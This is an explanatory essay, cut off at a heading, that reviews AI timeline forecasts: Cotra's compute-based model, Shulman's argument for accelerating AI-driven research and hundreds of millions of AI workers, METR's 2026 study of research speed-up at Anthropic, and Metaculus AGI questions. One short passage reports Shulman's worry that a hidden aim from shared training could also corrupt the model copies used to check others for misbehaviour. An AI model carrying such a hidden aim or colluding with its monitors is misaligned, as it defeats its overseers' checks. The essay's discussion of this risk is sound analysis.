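Cotra took her estimate mainly from a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. The computation needed halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year.

She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could work directly on a narrow image-recognition benchmark but not on a transformative model that didn't exist. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her forecasting model, and that she expected many readers to change her numbers.

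Cotra's choice of evidence contributed more to the late date than her caution did. If she had used the 16-month figure unchanged, the simplified calculation would still give about 2045. Reaching 2036 requires Epoch's threefold growth, which is well above anything in the image-classifier data. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task, on which researchers had already found most of the simple improvements. The most advanced AI had more room to improve, and later work found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks.

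The threefold figure is uncertain. Crox notes that it comes from few data points and a mixture of tests, and that Epoch couldn't separate better algorithms from better training data. Comparing models that different developers chose to build can also bias the estimate. It comes out too low if the teams with the best algorithms also train the largest models, because some of the gains from algorithms are then attributed to computing power, and too high if the best algorithms come from teams with little computing power.

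Efficiency may not have a single growth rate. Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, do better than older designs in large models but worse in small ones, so how much they improved efficiency depends on the size of the model measured.

Still, uncertainty about algorithmic progress affects the date less than it did in 2020. With physical computing growing 3.6-fold a year, the date is 2036 if algorithmic progress is 1.5-fold a year and 2030 if it is fourfold a year.

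Cotra's starting point may also have been wrong. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on David Schneider-Joseph's objection to her estimate of how far the algorithms of 2020 fell short of the brain. She based it largely on comparisons of human designs with evolution's, such as dialysis machines with kidneys. Those comparisons contain almost no information about the algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. Yet the model starts counting algorithmic improvements from 2020. By Cotra's own growth rate, twenty years of progress are worth a factor of about 200, so dating the estimate wrongly could matter a good deal. The objection doesn't apply to the whole requirement, because she took the number of training examples from machine-learning results of the time.

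### How the critics did

The blogger Nostalgebraist exaggerated when he argued that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated one assumption, that chips would keep getting cheaper. In the simplified calculation with her inputs, cheaper chips account for less than four of the twelve orders of magnitude, and bigger budgets account for nearly five. But he also pointed out in passing that the forecast for algorithms was based on one paper about image classifiers. His complaint that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things has held up very well. She put most of her effort into the requirement, where nobody could get good data, and much less into a growth rate that turned out to change the forecast date by more than a decade.

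Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used a wide distribution for the training requirement but single values for the rates at which chips and algorithms would improve. He also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed, although he had two more years of data. In the table above, changing the value for algorithms from 1.3 to 3.0 moves the date by 16 years, so a model that treated both values as possible would have put much more probability on the early 2030s. Cotra's model gave only about an 8% chance of arrival before 2030.

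Yudkowsky's record is harder to judge. He expected transformative AI sooner than Cotra did, because either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better. Forecasts have since moved much closer to his view. But Alexander argues that no new paradigm has appeared, and that progress has followed measurable trends much as Cotra expected.

Some of Alexander's readers on the forum LessWrong disagree. They point to models that reason at length before answering, which use extra computation when they run instead of during training. GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. These readers think this is exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky warned about. Others reply that reasoning at length soon costs more than hiring a person, so it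 can't replace bigger training runs for long. Yudkowsky seems to deserve partial credit, because the change was real and Cotra's model didn't account for it, but training computation still matters.

An odd episode in 2022 gives some support to his complaint about the method. Research on a language model called Chinchilla showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little data. Correcting this would give them better models for the same money. But Cotra's framework sets the size of the model by comparison with the brain, so she took the result to mean that a transformative model would need more data, which pushed her forecast later. One commenter on the two-year update thought it absurd that a cheaper way to train AI should delay its arrival. That objection seems right, at least if a smaller model would be enough.

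Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* defends the report as a tool for informing forecasts that was never meant to generate a complete one. Alexander argues in its defence that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. His critics on LessWrong see little reason to trust the middle estimate if the same procedure produced several that nobody believes.

Critics also object that a model which can give either 2030 or 2050 shows very little. Kokotajlo, for example, recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each input to a value he considered better, and getting a median of about 2030. A sceptic suggested that people who do this start with a date and then look for inputs that produce it. Kokotajlo answered that he thinks working through the inputs changed his mind about the date. He admits that it is hard to be sure, and that intuition still plays a central part in his forecasts.

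The output alone is weak evidence, as the sceptic says, but some inputs are harder than others to adjust to fit a preferred date. Epoch could measure spending, chip prices and, less reliably, algorithmic progress without having any date in mind, and those measurements account for most of the difference between 2052 and 2032 in the simplified calculation. The requirement of some 10³⁴ FLOP is still a guess, but an error in it changes the date less when growth is faster. If the guess is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the date moves by about eight years at Cotra's growth rate but only about three at Epoch's, provided that Epoch's rate continues for that long.

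## How does Carl Shulman get from useful AI to hundreds of millions of AI workers?

Cotra's model projects algorithms, chip prices and budgets as though people will keep doing the research. Carl Shulman considers what happens once AI takes over some of it. He thinks AI would then improve faster and faster, until AI systems were doing the work of hundreds of millions of people. Shulman has advised Open Philanthropy, and his earlier work led to Davidson's 2023 model of research feedback. He explained the argument at length in a June 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*.

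### Doublings in and doublings out

Shulman begins with computer chips because the historical data are good. He relies on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, which compares research effort with results in several industries. Over the period Shulman cites, the computing power a dollar could buy rose a millionfold, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. Some people see this as evidence of diminishing returns that must eventually lead to stagnation.

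Shulman counts doublings instead. The millionfold increase in output is about 20 doublings, and the 18-fold increase in research effort is slightly more than four, so the industry got about 4.8 doublings of output for each doubling of effort. Patel's figures from the same paper give a ratio of about 4.4, based on a 35% annual increase in transistor density for 7% more researchers. Shulman thought the ratio had since fallen a bit as chips approached their physical limits.

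As long as people design the chips, cheaper computing adds few designers. But if an AI can do a designer's job, twice as much computing power can run twice as many designers. A millionfold increase in computing power would then supply far more than the 18-fold increase in labour that the industry needed. Each doubling might even be worth more than twice the workforce, because developers could use some of the extra computing power to train a more capable model.

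Shulman thinks the closest precedent is the long-run growth of human civilisation. Farming fed more people, more people made more discoveries, and some of those discoveries fed still more people.

### The condition for acceleration

Let *r* be the number of doublings of output that researchers get from one doubling of research effort. Each new doubling of output takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. If AI does all the research, the workforce has also doubled in the meantime. So:

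**Length of next doubling = length of last doubling × 2^(1/*r*) / 2**

The doublings get shorter if *r* is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. In these examples, the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Each doubling's length relative to the last | First four doublings (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 0.58 | 12, 6.9, 4.0, 2.3 |
| 2.6 | 0.65 | 12, 7.8, 5.1, 3.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 12, 16.2, 21.7, 29.3 |

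With the historical ratio for chips, 4.8, the formula gives an unlimited number of doublings in about 28 months. That can't happen, and Shulman expects progress to slow again as it nears the limits of the available hardware. The value of 2.6 corresponds to his guess that, for AI software, each doubling might take 25% to 35% more effort than the last.

When *r* is 1, the growing workforce exactly offsets the growing difficulty, and progress continues at a steady exponential rate. When *r* is 0.7, progress slows down even though AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that a machine able to design better machines need not cause an intelligence explosion, because ideas could become harder to find faster than the machines improve. The statistician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that such a machine would unquestionably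 cause one.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that progress can speed up in calendar time even as ideas get harder to find and each improvement takes more work, provided that the capacity to do the work grows faster. The formula already accounts for diminishing returns, so anyone who objects on that basis needs to show that *r* is low enough to rule out acceleration.

The formula depends on three strong assumptions: that AI does all the research, that doubling the number of AI workers doubles the research done each month, and that nothing else runs short.

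### Why software would come first

A better chip design helps only with chips made after it. Nvidia, which designs most of the graphics processing units (GPUs) used for AI, has another company, TSMC, manufacture its designs, and the first new chips arrive months later. But developers can apply a better algorithm almost immediately to every GPU they already have. Shulman therefore expects software to improve first and chips later.

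He expects robots to take longer still, although he thinks the delay could be surprisingly short. At first, AI could direct human workers through headsets and smartphones, since billions of human hands are underused. Car factories could then switch to making robots. Shulman estimates that these factories produce enough machinery each year, by mass, for a billion human-sized robots, and that the robot population could eventually double within months. This argument is more speculative than the one about software because it depends on factories and supply chains that nobody has built.

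This process can begin before AI matches people at everything. Shulman says it depends on how much AI contributes. A fax machine that makes office workers 0.1% more productive won't cause explosive growth, but the feedback becomes important when AI contributes about as much to research as people do, which he describes as a 50% to 100% boost to their productivity. In 2023 he used an estimate that software progress doubled effective compute every eight months. Doubling the pace would reduce that to four months, and the resulting better AI might boost researchers' productivity by 200%.

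AI systems much weaker than people could provide such a boost because they are cheap to run in huge numbers. Developers can generate many answers to a question and take a majority vote, or search through possible moves as the Go program AlphaGo did. No company would pay its staff to write a billion programming problems, but developers can have AI write them, together with tests that check the answers, and then train the next model on them.

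Shulman thinks AI development would be "deep, deep into an intelligence explosion" by the time AI has all the abilities of a human researcher as well as the usual advantages of software. By then, the time it takes for software improvements to double effective compute might have fallen to between one and four months.

Patel objected that a few exceptional researchers, such as Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, might be responsible for most of the progress, in which case automating everyone else's routine work would achieve little. Shulman saw a lot of truth in this. He gave the example of a self-driving car with ten times the human accident rate, which would cost so much to insure that saving the driver's wages wouldn't matter. He thought this kind of unreliability was why the feedback hadn't started by 2023.

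But top researchers also spend time on code and on questions outside their specialty, and AI can do some things in quantities that no human team would attempt. If the bottlenecks are strong, most of the gains come late, when AI can also do the hardest parts of the job. The acceleration would then be later and more sudden, with less warning from the effects of weaker systems.

### The dates Shulman gave

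Shulman told Patel that he put about half his probability on AGI arriving during the current rapid growth in computing, if people ever build it, and he expected that growth to last for "the next 10 years or so." He didn't give a median year, but counting from June 2023, this comes to roughly a 50% chance by the mid-2030s. By AGI he seems to mean AI that can replace human researchers, although he didn't give an exact threshold. In the 2000s he had expected it around the middle of the century.

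Shulman's reasoning resembles Cotra's but is much simpler. Researchers probably couldn't have built AGI with the computing a fruit fly's brain does in a minute, but they should be able to build it with less than it would take to repeat evolution by brute force. He starts by spreading his probability roughly evenly over the orders of magnitude between these two amounts, with some on 10²⁵ operations, some on 10³⁰ and some on 10³⁵.

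The chance of AGI in a given year then depends on how fast developers move through this range. The computing used to train AI systems has grown by more than 20 orders of magnitude since 1952. Slightly more than half of that growth came before 2010 and the rest in the next 13 years, when the pace was about four times as fast. Shulman estimated that the current expansion would cover about half of the remaining distance, so he assigned about half of the probability of AGI to that period. The rapid improvement of language models made him more confident.

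This is a reasonable way to start when nobody knows the requirement, but the answer depends on the upper limit of the range. Suppose the expansion takes training runs from 10²⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP. It then covers half the range if the upper limit is 10³⁵, but less than a third if the limit is 10⁴¹, Cotra's median for the evolution anchor. We also can't infer much from the forecast about which year within the decade is most likely.

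### How long spending can keep growing

Shulman concentrates his probability in one decade mostly because of spending. Patel put the cost of training GPT-4 at $50 million to $100 million, so a model with ten thousand times the budget would cost up to a trillion dollars. Shulman responded by considering whether each step up in spending would seem worthwhile to companies when they reached it.

Shulman was sure that large technology companies would spend a billion dollars on a training run. They had research budgets of tens of billions, and Google and Microsoft were discussing one percentage point of the search market as worth a billion dollars. He thought spending could reach $100 billion if bigger models kept opening up new uses. Existing chip factories could supply a run of that size, since Nvidia accounted for less than 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2021, and many of Nvidia's chips were for gaming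 rather than AI.

A trillion-dollar training run would require new factories, which take years to build. But the potential revenue is enormous, because the world pays $50 trillion to $70 trillion in wages each year. Shulman suggests that a GPU costing tens of thousands of dollars might bring in close to $10 million a year if it ran an AI as good as a top software engineer. If companies were earning that much, they could pay far more than usual to have chip factories built quickly.

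Revenue from one model also pays for the next, which creates another feedback loop. Shulman says this loop could fail if companies spent $100 billion and still didn't have AI good enough to take over the research, while software progress slowed because the field had already attracted most of the physicists and computer scientists it was going to. After that, budgets could grow only about as fast as the economy. People can move a large share of the world's resources into AI only once, so Shulman gives a much lower chance per year of reaching such AI in the decades after the expansion.

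Local opposition, as well as economics, may limit how many data centres get built. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They also note that AI companies pay for most of their spending with investors' money rather than revenue. The companies can therefore spend money before they have earned it from AI, but they can lose that funding if investors lose confidence.

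Shulman's timeline dates from June 2023, and it helps to give that date when quoting it, because he doesn't appear to have published a newer forecast with dates. A later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, expands on what he expects after AGI, when the world would soon have at least 10 million top AI researchers instead of 10,000.

### Where the hundreds of millions come from

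In 2023 Shulman said that existing factories could make tens of millions of advanced GPUs a year. He supposed that each one could run an AI as efficient as a human brain and do the work of 40 people or more. At 40 people each, ten million GPUs would do the work of 400 million people, compared with the tens of thousands who were then working on AI research.

Shulman didn't break down the factor of 40 exactly. An AI can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as long as a person. That leaves a factor of about ten for skill, knowledge and concentration. To support this, he points out that the most capable people earn far more than average and that no human engineer has a thousand years of experience with the latest tools.

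The 400 million are worker equivalents, which ten million AIs could supply if each were as productive as 40 workers. In the later interview, Shulman said that an H100, an Nvidia chip costing tens of thousands of dollars, can perhaps do as much computation as a human brain. If so, ten million H100s would add only about 0.1% to the computation done by the world's eight billion human brains. The 400 million figure therefore depends on the assumed productivity of each AI, and nobody has shown that an H100 can run even one AI that matches a human researcher across the whole job.

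In Cold Takes, Karnofsky estimates the number of copies by dividing the 10³⁰ FLOP used to train the system by the 3.15 × 10²¹ FLOP that one copy would use in a year, which gives about 317 million.

Karnofsky's result depends on training taking vastly more computation than running the trained AI, and on the developer being free to use the same computers to run copies afterwards. He treats each copy as one AI with roughly the abilities of one skilled person, so he doesn't need a factor like Shulman's 40. The number of copies that can run at once also depends on how long the training took. If the computers did 10³⁰ FLOP in three months instead of a year, they could run about 1.3 billion copies at a time.

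Oddly, this calculation gives more copies the more compute the AI takes to train. If training took only 10²⁷ FLOP, the same division would give about 300,000. With Cotra's median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP for medium horizons, and her 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run a copy, it would give about 95 billion. A way to train AGI with less compute would therefore bring AGI sooner but leave the developer with far fewer copies at first. The developer could rent more computers, and the supply of chips would then set the limit, as it does in Shulman's version.

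The two methods use different quantities, and both give hundreds of millions of AI workers. Their agreement isn't much reassurance, though, because plausible changes to either set of quantities would change the answer by a factor of a thousand.

Both also leave out the computing power needed for anything besides running the workers. If every GPU is running an AI researcher, none is left for the researchers' experiments. A company that gave nine-tenths of its chips to experiments would have a tenth as many workers.

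### What counts as one AI

These calculations count each running copy of an AI model as one worker, but a copy is less like a person than that word suggests. It may exist for a minute or a month. Shulman told Patel that counts of AI researchers often describe their effective population, meaning the number of people it would take to have the same effect. He expects large models to do the difficult thinking and direct many smaller ones, much as managers use staff and tools.

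The number of copies can therefore be higher or lower than the number of workers they replace. Shulman imagines that early in the process thousands of weak AIs together do the job of one person, and that later one AI does the job of 40 people. A company could report a million running agents at either stage, so we couldn't judge from that number alone how much work they could do.

Shulman also doubts that copies of a model count as separate AIs for safety purposes. Developers fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 for different purposes, including judging other versions' answers. A hidden aim from their shared training could therefore also affect the versions that check for misbehaviour. For questions about coordination, counting separately trained models may be more useful than counting copies.

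Some forecasts still involve very large numbers of AI workers. In lectures in November 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said there could soon be billions of AI agents that think much faster than people and are better than the best humans at almost everything (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He expects much faster gains in AI capabilities within a year or two. Christiano's billions of agents would be far more capable than people, whereas Karnofsky's argument requires only human-level copies.

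### What could stop the doublings from getting shorter

AI researchers have to test most of their ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. If AI multiplies the number of researchers while the supply of chips stays fixed, many of them may have to wait to run their experiments.

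The formula for *r* can include this. Suppose that doubling the AI workforce, with no extra chips for experiments, multiplies research effort by 2^*a*, where *a* is less than 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − *a*) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if *r* × *a* is more than 1. If *r* is 4.8, an *a* of 0.21 is enough. Shulman's software estimate requires an *a* of about 0.38. If *r* is 1, the doublings can't get shorter unless experiments increase too.

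Nobody has a good estimate of *a*. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive. Shulman agreed with Patel that experiments on very large models would be expensive, and suggested that AI researchers could learn from small networks and short problems instead. Better algorithms should also make many experiments cheaper. But small experiments may miss the improvements that work only at large scale.

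That dependence on scale is also a problem for Shulman's claim that software can improve quickly on existing chips. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that much of the algorithmic progress so far has mainly benefited large training runs. In an extreme case, an improved algorithm might be useless until somebody had enough computing power to exploit it, so software would soon stop improving if chips stopped improving and nobody built more of them. Shulman accepts a weaker version of this point. He told Patel that some apparent software progress comes from having more computing power to find better methods.

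Even if AI is extremely good at one part of the research, another part can limit overall progress. Suppose that training requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute. If AI reduces the compute needed for one to almost nothing but can't improve the other, total efficiency at most doubles. An algorithm already at 50% of its maximum efficiency can also double only once more. Cunningham and colleagues expect cases like these to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

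Another question is whether having more researchers can make up for having less time. Phil Trammell wrote in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), that limits on parallel work could delay a technological singularity even after AI has automated research. Shulman thinks the number of researchers has historically mattered more than the time they had. He adds that AIs could run 10 or 100 times as fast as people, which would speed up thinking but not the experiments they have to wait for.

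Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises several arguments from autumn 2026 that an explosion isn't close. The technologist Ramez Naam cited OpenAI data in which AI could automate only short pieces of research, and argued that swarms of agents are less effective than many people believe. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of progress in AI has required more resources than the last, and estimated that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. On the other side, Patel argued that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI had very quickly gone from useless to superhuman by combining persistence with broad knowledge.

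The economists' finding is compatible with Shulman's argument unless costs are rising fast enough to put *r* below the threshold. Naam's point about swarms is a stronger objection, because both headcounts assume that a huge number of copies can do a correspondingly huge amount of useful work.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used published data to make a rough estimate of the strength of the feedback. They looked for a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of people and chips stayed the same. This happens when the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

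- the return to research effort, which is *r*;
- how much research effort increases as AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes as algorithms improve.

Shulman's simple version leaves only *r*, because it assumes that each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research workforce.

The new estimate of *r* is much lower than Shulman's. Each year, algorithms became about three times as efficient, but the number of staff and the supply of chips for experiments also roughly tripled, which puts *r* at about 1. Shulman used data in which the number of people working on AI software took several years to double. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of research effort and from how fast AI companies have since grown.

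Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. With *r* at 1, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. They estimate the actual gain at about 9%. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers later reported working about four times as fast. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded, but Cunningham and colleagues say the engineers' figure is very likely too high.

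Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points, which at 9% a point would raise research effort by almost half. But each doubling would need twice the effort of the last, so it would take about 35% longer unless companies added people or chips. The table of doublings shows the same slowdown in the row where *r* is 0.7.

This estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. The same paper lists a newer estimate that algorithms have been improving tenfold a year. Using that instead of the threefold figure would raise *r* to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% a point, so the feedback would already be strong enough. But if AI has only doubled the speed of research, as in the more optimistic answers to a METR survey of technical workers, the gain is about 4% a point, which is below even the lower threshold.

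Averaging over 16 points also hides any recent rise in the gain per point, and the researchers think there has been one. They leave out the loop through revenue and investment because they expect it to be slower. Their conclusion that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining seems a reasonable best guess for mid-2026, but I wouldn't use it to rule out such an acceleration in 2027.

### What METR found at Anthropic

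More direct evidence came on 5 November 2026, when the evaluation group METR published an 11-week investigation of research at Anthropic. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On that guess, AI alone would have raised the pace by about 70%, within the 50% to 100% boost at which Shulman said the feedback becomes important. The comparison is loose because Shulman was talking about researchers' productivity, while METR measured the models' progress.

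The AI mostly worked as an assistant. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. This fits Shulman's expectation that the process would start before AI could fully replace a researcher.

Employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, and the gap between 12 and 1.9 is a good reason to distrust any estimate of research progress based on how fast people feel they are working. Some of the gap may be real, though, because an engineer who finishes the code sooner still has to wait for experiments and colleagues.

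The figure of 1.9 also has problems. Infobae reports that METR's wider range, which allows for more than statistical error, was 1.3 to 3. The index uses tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may improve faster on these than on real work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. And Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

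Much of the evidence comes from unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Anthropic made one jump with its Mythos model and otherwise progressed at the old rate. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. Naam argued in September that there was no sign of acceleration, and METR's data are evidence against that, at least for one company.

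Mowshowitz also quotes Cotra, who now works at METR. She reads the report to mean that Anthropic has probably already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

METR's result is consistent with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues. AI can double the pace of research once without making each later doubling shorter, and Anthropic's staff and chips were not fixed during the year. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times. Anthropic's pace should keep rising even without faster growth in staff or computing if the feedback is self-sustaining, but should level off at around twice the old rate if its AI assistants have provided a one-off boost.

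## What do the Metaculus questions on general AI measure?

Cotra and Shulman both reason from computing power to a date. Metaculus collects dates from nearly two thousand people, who may reason in different ways but forecast the same event for each question. Its two questions on general AI are each settled when a single system passes four tests. On 26 October 2026, the median forecast was 3 September 2027 for the weak question and 8 November 2030 for the strong one. These dates are not forecasts of transformative AI, because passing the tests is neither necessary nor sufficient for AI to change the world.

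### How the site combines forecasts

Anyone can sign up and forecast on Metaculus. On a question about when something will happen, each user enters a probability distribution over dates and can revise it at any time. Metaculus combines these forecasts into a Community Prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. With equal weights, if three people give an event 80%, 60% and 20%, the median is 60%, and it is still 60% if the third person switches to 1%.

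Cranks and experts therefore both have little influence on the median. A critic quoted in *Metaculus and medians* complains that users can't bet more when they know more, so a bluffer counts as much as a specialist. Metaculus also leaves bots out of the median by default, although an AI won its seasonal forecasting tournament for the first time in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

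Forecasters don't stake money. Metaculus's *Less Noise, More Truth* says they want to be right, to learn and to contribute to a public resource, and that they compete for leaderboard places, medals and tournament prizes. The scoring rule gives users the best average result if they state what they really believe. Metaculus's *Scores FAQ* explains that a user's score is averaged over the whole period until the scheduled closing date, and that any time left after an early resolution counts as zero. Otherwise, users could exploit a question such as whether somebody will land on the Moon before 2030. Only a "yes" can settle that question early, so they could start near 100% and lower their forecast as the deadline approached.

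Under the rule, forecasters can earn very few points on the AGI questions. The weak question opened in January 2020 and closes in 2200. If it resolves in September 2027, fewer than eight of those 180 years will count. On questions about a date or a quantity, the best possible score is 183 points and the average is 13. Perfect forecasts from the first day would earn about eight points on the weak question, and somebody who joined in October 2026 would earn less than one point even with perfect forecasts. The scores give people almost no reason to keep an AGI forecast up to date, so those who do presumably care about the answer.

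### The tests

The Metaculus question on weakly general AI is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the question's original text, which sets four tasks that a typical college-educated person could easily complete.

- **Conversation:** reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize. The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest, and no program ever won the silver medal.
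- **Language understanding:** score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as Winogrande. These are sentences that take common sense to interpret. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to work out that "it" means the trophy.
- **School mathematics:** match the 75th percentile of students on the full maths section of the SAT, the American college admissions exam, working from images of the pages. In 2016 this took a score of 600. The training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
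- **A video game:** learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The strong question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, opened in August 2020. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on the play-money prediction market Manifold, gives its criteria. For the strong question, the tasks need only be ones that at least some people can do.

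- **Conversation:** pass a two-hour Turing test that includes text, images and audio. The judges receive instructions to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants.
- **Robotics:** assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. The system may use any suitable robot body.
- **Knowledge:** average at least 90% on a dataset of questions from many academic subjects, compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues and usually known as MMLU.
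- **Programming:** solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark at the first attempt.

An older version of the knowledge test required 75% in every subject as well as a minimum average. By March 2026, the test required only the average, according to the text preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

Both questions require a single unified system to do all the tasks. It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe what it sees while it plays the game. This requirement excludes a bundle of specialised programs behind a common interface. It doesn't make clear whether a language model would qualify if it wrote and trained its own game-playing program, as current AI agents might do.

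A public demonstration or a credible statement from the developers that their system would pass can settle either question. If people dispute the result of the weak question, its author and two AI experts vote. A similar committee can settle the strong question on its own initiative. For both questions, the official date is the day somebody first described the system and its abilities in public, even if the judgement comes much later.

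### What is holding up resolution

Both questions were still open on 26 October 2026, although AI systems appear to have passed some of the tests years ago. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 on SAT maths and 87.5% on Winogrande, and much better models have followed. Leading models have averaged above 90% on MMLU since 2024. Developers now seldom publish APPS scores, but they test their models on much harder programming problems.

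Even the maths result might not count under a literal reading of the criteria, because a model trained on much of the internet probably had more than ten SAT exams in its training data. Outsiders usually can't check this. Some later copies of the criteria leave out the limit on SAT exams in the training data.

People disagree about which of the weak question's tests is hardest for AI. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the conversation, because this is the only test in which someone is trying to make the machine fail. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported in 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of trials. But those conversations lasted five minutes, and a prepared judge with more time would be harder to fool. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against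 it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement that one system pass every test. Specialised programs had explored all 24 rooms of the game before the question opened, but only after thousands of hours' worth of play.

No developer appears to have shown a general-purpose model completing the game within the limit or building the Ferrari, and there is little commercial reason to try either. The weak question's date therefore depends partly on when somebody chooses to run the test, or when a developer says publicly that its system would pass.

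### How the dates have moved

In early 2020, forecasters expected the weak system around 2051, judging by a report in The Decoder that a later median, January 2026, was about 25 years earlier than the first forecasts. Other undated medians from before the end of 2024 range from October 2025 to November 2027. The strong question's median was 2049 in 2021 and 2033 in 2023. More recent medians have moved both earlier and later. The table gives the middle 50% range in brackets where known.

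| Date of reading | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2024 | Dec 2026 (Sep 2025 to Oct 2029) | – |
| 22 February 2025 | – | Apr 2030 (Oct 2026 to Apr 2038) |
| 18 July 2025 | May 2027 (Dec 2025 to May 2030) | – |
| 9 August 2025 | – | Jul 2032 (Nov 2027 to Dec 2041) |
| 30 October 2025 | Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 (Oct 2028 to Jun 2045) |
| 20 March 2026 | Apr 2028 | Aug 2032 |
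| 20 June 2026 | Jun 2028 (Nov 2026 to Mar 2032) | Feb 2033 (Mar 2029 to Jun 2041) |
| 26 October 2026 | Sep 2027 (Sep 2026 to Nov 2029) | Nov 2030 (Mar 2028 to Oct 2036) |

From December 2024 to June 2026, the weak question's median was always about two years away. The median moved later in 2025 by roughly as much as it could have through the passage of time alone, without forecasters changing their minds. The December 2024 forecast put a quarter of the probability before 10 September 2025. Once that date had passed without a result, the median of the remaining distribution would have been in late 2027 or early 2028. The actual median at the end of October 2025 was 17 October 2027.

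The strong question is different because even the early end of its range was still in the future when its median moved more than two years later, between February and August 2025. Either forecasters became less confident, or the group of forecasters changed. The number of forecasters rose from 1,499 to 1,741 in those months, and Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight.

Both medians moved earlier between June and October 2026, the weak one by almost ten months and the strong one by more than two years. They may well be earlier still by now, because METR's November report on Anthropic led many people to shorten their timelines, as Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes.

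### Too easy, or too hard?

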